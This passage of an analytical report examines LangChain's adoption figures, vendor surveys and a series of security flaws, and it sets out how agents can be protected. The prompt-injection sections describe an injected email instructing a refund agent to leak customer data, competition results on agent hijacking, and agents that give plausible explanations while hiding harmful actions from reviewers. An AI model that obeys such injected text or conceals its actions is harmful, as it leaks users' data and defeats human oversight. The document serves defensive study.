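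Use has grown much faster. In October 2025 LangChain reported that LangSmith's monthly trace volume had risen twelvefold in a year, and Crowder now puts it at billions of agent runs a month. Most of the growth may therefore have come from organisations running more agents, or running them more often. Clay, a sales software company, uses LangSmith to monitor hundreds of millions of runs a month, according to a LangChain press release (2026).

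LangChain claims in a press release that LangSmith cut the time Workday needs to deploy a new agent from five months to under a day. Workday makes personnel and finance software, and its venture arm is an investor in LangChain. The release doesn't describe what the five months included. Perhaps Workday spent much of that time on security reviews and shared infrastructure for its first agents, which later ones could reuse with any supplier's tools. The claim also leaves out how long it takes to design and test an agent before deployment. Workday may well have saved a lot of time, but this comparison is not good evidence of how much another customer would save.

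Huang's *LangChain*, a post about the Series B, names Klarna, a Swedish payments company, as a LangGraph user. In February 2024 Klarna announced that its customer service assistant had handled two-thirds of its service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with lower quality. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Siemiatkowski was criticising Klarna's staffing decisions, not LangChain's software. Still, the number of chats an agent handles is a poor measure of whether it has replaced the people who used to handle them.

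### Who answers the surveys

LangChain also publishes surveys of people who work with agents. For *State of AI Agents* (2024), it surveyed more than 1,300 people, and about 51 percent said they had agents in production. For *State of Agent Engineering*, it collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025, and 57.3 percent of respondents said they had agents in production. In the later survey, 89 percent had some way of observing their agents, but only 52.4 percent tested them on datasets. About a third named quality as the biggest barrier to putting agents into production.

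The samples are large but not representative of businesses in general. In the 2025 survey, 63 percent of respondents worked in technology, and 49 percent were at organisations with fewer than 100 people. The survey was open to anyone, and in November 2026 LangChain was recruiting for the next one with a banner on its own website that offered a chance to win company merchandise. People who see such a banner are probably much more likely than most to be building agents already. LangChain presents the rise from 51 to 57.3 percent as growth, but it may also reflect a change in who answered.

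Other vendors' surveys have similar problems. Inngest's *2026 durable execution benchmark report* (2026) found that 68 percent of 130 engineers were building AI workflows in production, but Inngest sells software for running such workflows.

The survey by Pan and colleagues is more independent, since researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led it. They collected 306 responses between July and October 2025 and based their main results on the 86 that described agents in production or in a pilot. Of the 111 respondents who gave their agent's stage, 82 percent said it was in one of those two stages. That figure is no better as an estimate of how common agents are, because the researchers recruited partly at events for people who build them.

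The surveys are more useful for learning how such people work, and their findings partly agree. LangChain found that 53.3 percent used LLM judges, close to the 52 percent in the Berkeley study. The surveys give different impressions of how widely frameworks are used. Many of LangChain's respondents mentioned agents they had built with LangChain or LangGraph, while 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built theirs without any outside framework. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to doubt that most serious agents run on software like LangChain's.

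## Security flaws and the dispute over responsibility

### Prompt injection

An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as emails, web pages and documents from a search. Prompt injection is such text that the model follows as an instruction. For example, a shop's refund agent might also read emails from suppliers. If one email contains an instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address, the model may follow it.

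Ordinary software can prevent a similar problem by sending a database its command and a customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. According to NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, a prompt has no such separation, because instructions and data reach the model as one piece of text. Developers can train models to ignore instructions in retrieved documents, but the model still has to distinguish instructions from data each time, and it sometimes fails.

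Tools determine how much harm a failure can do. A chatbot without tools can only give a wrong or rude reply, but an agent can send emails, pay refunds or delete files, using whatever access its developer has given it.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured how often such attacks work by holding a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool calls, coding and operating a computer through its screen. In each, the attacker controlled a single piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a file. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

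Attackers succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or roughly 3 percent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack.

These are rates per attempt, and a real attacker can often try again. If attempts were independent, a 0.5 percent rate would mean a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 200 tries (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). But the competitors could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may be harder to fool.

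### Model output run as code

LangChain's most serious early flaws were in features that worked as designed. A chain called llm_math answered arithmetic questions by having a model write Python code, which the program treated as safe and ran. Anyone who could type a question could therefore get the model to write other code, and might then read or delete whatever the server had access to.

MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) is the official record of this flaw. A CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue. Most entries have a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much an attacker could gain. The score doesn't measure how often the flaw has been exploited. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives this flaw a score of 9.8.

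SQLDatabaseChain had a similar weakness. It let people ask questions about a database in plain language and ran whatever query the model wrote. OSV's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, scores the flaw at 7.5, counting only the exposure of confidential data. A chain whose database login allowed changes could presumably also have altered or deleted records.

LangChain was slow to fix the flaw in llm_math. According to NVIDIA, whose security team was one of several to find the flaw independently, the first public report came on 30 January 2023 and two more followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because LangChain had not yet fixed the problem. NVIDIA found that version 0.0.141 blocked the attack.

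In July 2023 LangChain began moving every component with a CVE into a separate package, langchain_experimental. Chase (2023), in *remove CVEs*, promised "Zero changes to functionality", so the move did not fix the flaws. It protected developers who had installed the main library but did not need these chains. Those who installed the new package to keep using the chains faced the same risks, though these were now more clearly labelled. That October, OSV's *GHSA-gjjr-63x4-v8cq* (2023) recorded a way to bypass an earlier fix to one of the moved chains, again with a score of 9.8.

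The maintainers doubted that the library itself could make such code safe. In *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, Gruevski (2023) wrote that confining Python and SQL was a well-known hard problem and that the library's checks could not replace a proper sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. Because a sandbox has to be outside the Python process it confines, Gruevski concluded that users must be responsible for setting one up.

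That is a good technical argument, but it does not justify letting the package run a model's code without first asking the developer. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-38459* (2024), langchain_experimental gave access to a Python tool without an opt-in step until version 0.0.61, in June 2024, after an earlier fix had proved incomplete. Yurtsev's *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* added a setting, allow_dangerous_code, that was off by default, almost a year after the move to the separate package.

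### Stored data turned back into objects

Programs often save an object, such as a prompt template, as text and rebuild it later. Rebuilding the object is called deserialization. It is risky when an attacker can influence the saved text, because creating some objects makes the program contact a server or run code.

LangChain labels its own saved objects with a reserved key. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) describes how langchain-core, the package underneath the rest of LangChain, did not check ordinary data for this key. When data containing the key was loaded again, the library treated it as one of its own objects. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3, partly because the data could come from a model. Prompt injection could influence some fields of a model's reply, and LangChain saved and reloaded those fields during routine work such as logging.

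A researcher at the security company Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December 2025. Cyata (2025) counted 12 affected features in LangChain's advisory. The main danger was exposure of environment variables, where developers commonly keep passwords and the keys to paid services. By default, the loading function filled in their values on request, and the researcher found that an attacker could send them to an outside server even without seeing the agent's replies. The researcher did not find a way to run arbitrary code through the loading function alone, though a later step in the program could make that possible.

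LangChain released patches on 23 December. They added the missing check, stopped environment variables from being filled in by default, and limited which objects the function may rebuild. LangChain awarded Cyata's researcher $4,000; the project's largest earlier bounty was $125. Tokarev (2026) writes in *LangDrained* that Cyera, a rival security company, had reported the same flaw on 3 December. If two teams found it at almost the same time, an attacker could have found it too.

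In 2026 the company disclosed related flaws in LangGraph. The library can keep a node's results in a cache to avoid repeating work. When its usual storage format failed, it fell back on pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. LangGraph loaded cached data without checking that it was safe, so someone who could write to the cache could run code inside the agent's program. Version 4.0.0 of the langgraph-checkpoint package turned the fallback off by default.

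This flaw, CVE-2026-27794, has two public descriptions that differ on what an attack requires. Zero Day Initiative, the Trend Micro programme that found it, says in *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) that remote attackers can exploit it without logging in. The maintainers' account, in OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026), adds that caching is off by default, that a developer must enable it for particular nodes, and that the attacker must already be able to write to the cache.

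The two sides gave the same answer to every question in the scoring system except how much access an attacker needs beforehand. For a flaw of this kind, the score is an impact value plus an exploitability value, rounded up. The exploitability value here is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × P,

where P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no privileges and 0.27 if the attacker needs high ones.

| | Zero Day Initiative | Maintainers |
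|---|---|---|
| Privileges needed | none | high |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Exploitability | 2.22 | 0.71 |
| Score | 8.1 | 6.6 |

Either answer can be right, depending on how a customer has set up the cache. An attacker needs no privileges if the cache is on a network server without a password, but has to break in first if it is on a well-protected private server. The maintainers' description is more useful to developers because it lets them tell whether a particular agent is at risk. Zero Day Initiative's advisory mentions neither the caching setting nor the need for write access, so a reader could easily conclude that every LangGraph agent was open to attack.

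GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes a similar problem with checkpoints. Someone able to alter a stored checkpoint might run code when LangGraph loaded it. The flaw has a severity score of 6.8, and version 4.1.1 fixes it. The maintainers called it a "defense-in-depth issue", meaning that it would make an existing break-in worse rather than let an attacker in.

Tokarev also reported CVE-2025-67644, scored at 7.3, in the version of LangGraph's checkpoint store that uses the SQLite database. Exploiting this flaw did not require write access. The search function protected the values people searched for but not the field names. If a company let its staff choose those names, an employee could see everyone's saved conversations. LangChain fixed the flaw six days after the report.

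### Shared prompts and accounts in LangSmith

LangSmith has a public hub where people can share prompts and agents. In June 2025 the security company Noma Security disclosed a flaw in the hub, which it named AgentSmith and which had a severity score of 8.8. The Hacker News reported that a shared agent could specify its own model server. Anyone who tried the agent would send that server their prompts and documents, and possibly the key to their OpenAI account. Noma had reported the problem on 29 October 2024, and LangChain released a fix on 6 November. LangChain also added warnings for people copying an agent that specifies its own server.

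According to Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data*, neither company found evidence of exploitation. In a statement quoted in BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*, LangChain described the victims as people who "actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts". That is accurate but a little unfair, because the hub exists so that people can try strangers' prompts.

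The package that developers use to connect their programs to LangSmith still had a similar weakness. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-45134, the package handled a stranger's public prompt much like one from the developer's own organisation. A prompt can specify which server receives the model calls, so a malicious one could divert private data and login details. The flaw has a score of 7.1. Since version 0.8.0, the package has fetched public prompts only if the developer sets an option whose name begins with "dangerously".

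The same advisory applies a "shared responsibility model" to prompts inside an organisation. LangChain is responsible for protecting the organisation from outside accounts, and the customer has to protect its own keys and review its prompts. This division seems fair. An intruder who can edit a company's prompts can change how its software behaves, and LangChain cannot tell that intruder from an employee.

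The account takeover flaw, CVE-2026-25750, affected people who were logged in to LangSmith. LangSmith's Studio tool accepted a server address from a web link and sent the user's login token to that server. An attacker with the token could do anything the user could, including read any customer data in LangSmith traces. *CVE-2026-25750 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists a severity score of 8.5 and notes that the victim had to click a malicious link and that each token expired after five minutes.

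Miggo Security reported the flaw on 1 December 2025, and LangChain patched it that month by requiring users to approve server addresses in advance. Customers running LangSmith on their own servers had to install an update, but cloud customers did not. LangChain found no evidence of exploitation. Two months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) recorded a flaw that let an outsider redirect trace data through a web request header. In all four cases, an outsider could choose where LangSmith's software sent private information.

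### Who should make an agent safe

Researchers mostly blame LangChain's defaults. Cyata praised the company's response in December 2025 but called the old settings too permissive. Tokarev points out that the three flaws Cyera reported are types that web developers have known about for decades. The third, CVE-2026-34070, let an outsider supply a prompt file that made LangChain read other files on the server. Cyera reported it on 3 December 2025, and LangChain published its fix on 26 March 2026.

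The company's own fixes are good evidence for this criticism. It turned off features that filled in environment variables, fell back to pickle, fetched strangers' prompts and ran model-written code without consent. Developers who need these features can still turn most of them on. Setting stricter defaults earlier would have caused some inconvenience, but it would have protected developers who had never heard of the features.

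Cyata and Cyera both sell products for managing such risks, and some of their claims are too broad. Tokarev describes three ways to take data from "any enterprise LangChain deployment". But one requires an application to load prompt files from outsiders, and another requires both the SQLite store and a search that lets users choose field names. The large download totals that both companies cite don't show how many applications meet those conditions.

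LangChain states its position most clearly in its rules for people who report flaws. It does not count prompt injection as a vulnerability in its open-source libraries unless an attacker uses it to exploit a fault in the libraries' code. It also excludes mistakes in a developer's own code and flaws that appear only under non-default settings. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) does not cover langchain_experimental, the package to which the company moved its riskiest chains.

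The rule on prompt injection is reasonable, since no framework can stop a model from misreading its input. The rule on settings is harder to apply. Caching is off by default, so a strict reading might exclude CVE-2026-27794, although in the same rules LangChain invites reports about settings that developers commonly use. If the company documents a feature and encourages people to turn it on, that feature should be safe to use.

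The maintainers also say they know of no exploitation of several of these flaws. This is more convincing for LangSmith's cloud service, because LangChain runs the servers and can search its own records. The libraries run on customers' computers, so LangChain would probably hear of an attack there only if the victim noticed it. A stolen password may also leave no sign of how the thief got it.

Langflow, a separate visual builder now owned by IBM, has a worse security record. People use it to assemble agents from ready-made blocks, many of them based on LangChain. Attackers have exploited its flaws, including CVE-2025-3248, which let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack in May 2025.

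The contrast doesn't prove that LangChain's code is better. Langflow is a complete server that attackers can find on the internet and attack the same way everywhere. LangChain is a component of many different programs, so an attacker has to work out how each one uses it. This makes mass attacks harder but offers less protection to a company targeted specifically.

Langflow also shows how an opt-in can fail. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), one of Langflow's blocks for analysing data files had LangChain's allow_dangerous_code setting permanently switched on, which let an attacker use prompt injection to run commands on the server. Langflow's developers were mainly at fault, since the setting's name made the danger clear. But the block's users never had the choice that LangChain had meant to give them.

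### Permissions, sandboxes and approval

LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that an agent may use any access it has. If its database login allows deletion, they should expect it to delete something eventually. A read-only login prevents that, but an agent that can also send email could still leak what it reads. The refund agent would be safer if it could look up only the order under discussion, since an injected instruction could then expose at most one customer's details.

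A sandbox would have contained much of the damage from llm_math, if the sandbox held no passwords or customer files. It is much less useful against the misuse of a legitimate tool. If the agent has permission to pay refunds, a fraudulent refund is an ordinary tool call that the sandbox has to allow.

A manager who has to approve that refund can stop it if they see that something is wrong. Dziemian and colleagues warn that records of an agent's actions are often too long for people to check effectively, and that a manipulated agent may give a plausible explanation for what it did. The manager should therefore see the exact amount and destination of a payment, not only the agent's summary.

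Small changes may still get through. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that changed only part of a legitimate answer. With up to three attempts per case, standard attacks succeeded in 3.2 percent of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while attacks that sought a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded in 36.7 percent. The test did not include human reviewers, but a manager who approves dozens of refunds a day could easily miss one altered account number.

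Requiring a manager to approve tool calls would have helped little against CVE-2025-68664, because the secrets could leak while LangChain was saving and reloading its own data, without any tool call to review. A firewall that let the program contact only a few approved servers could have blocked the route Cyata found, but developers still needed to install the patch to remove the flaw.
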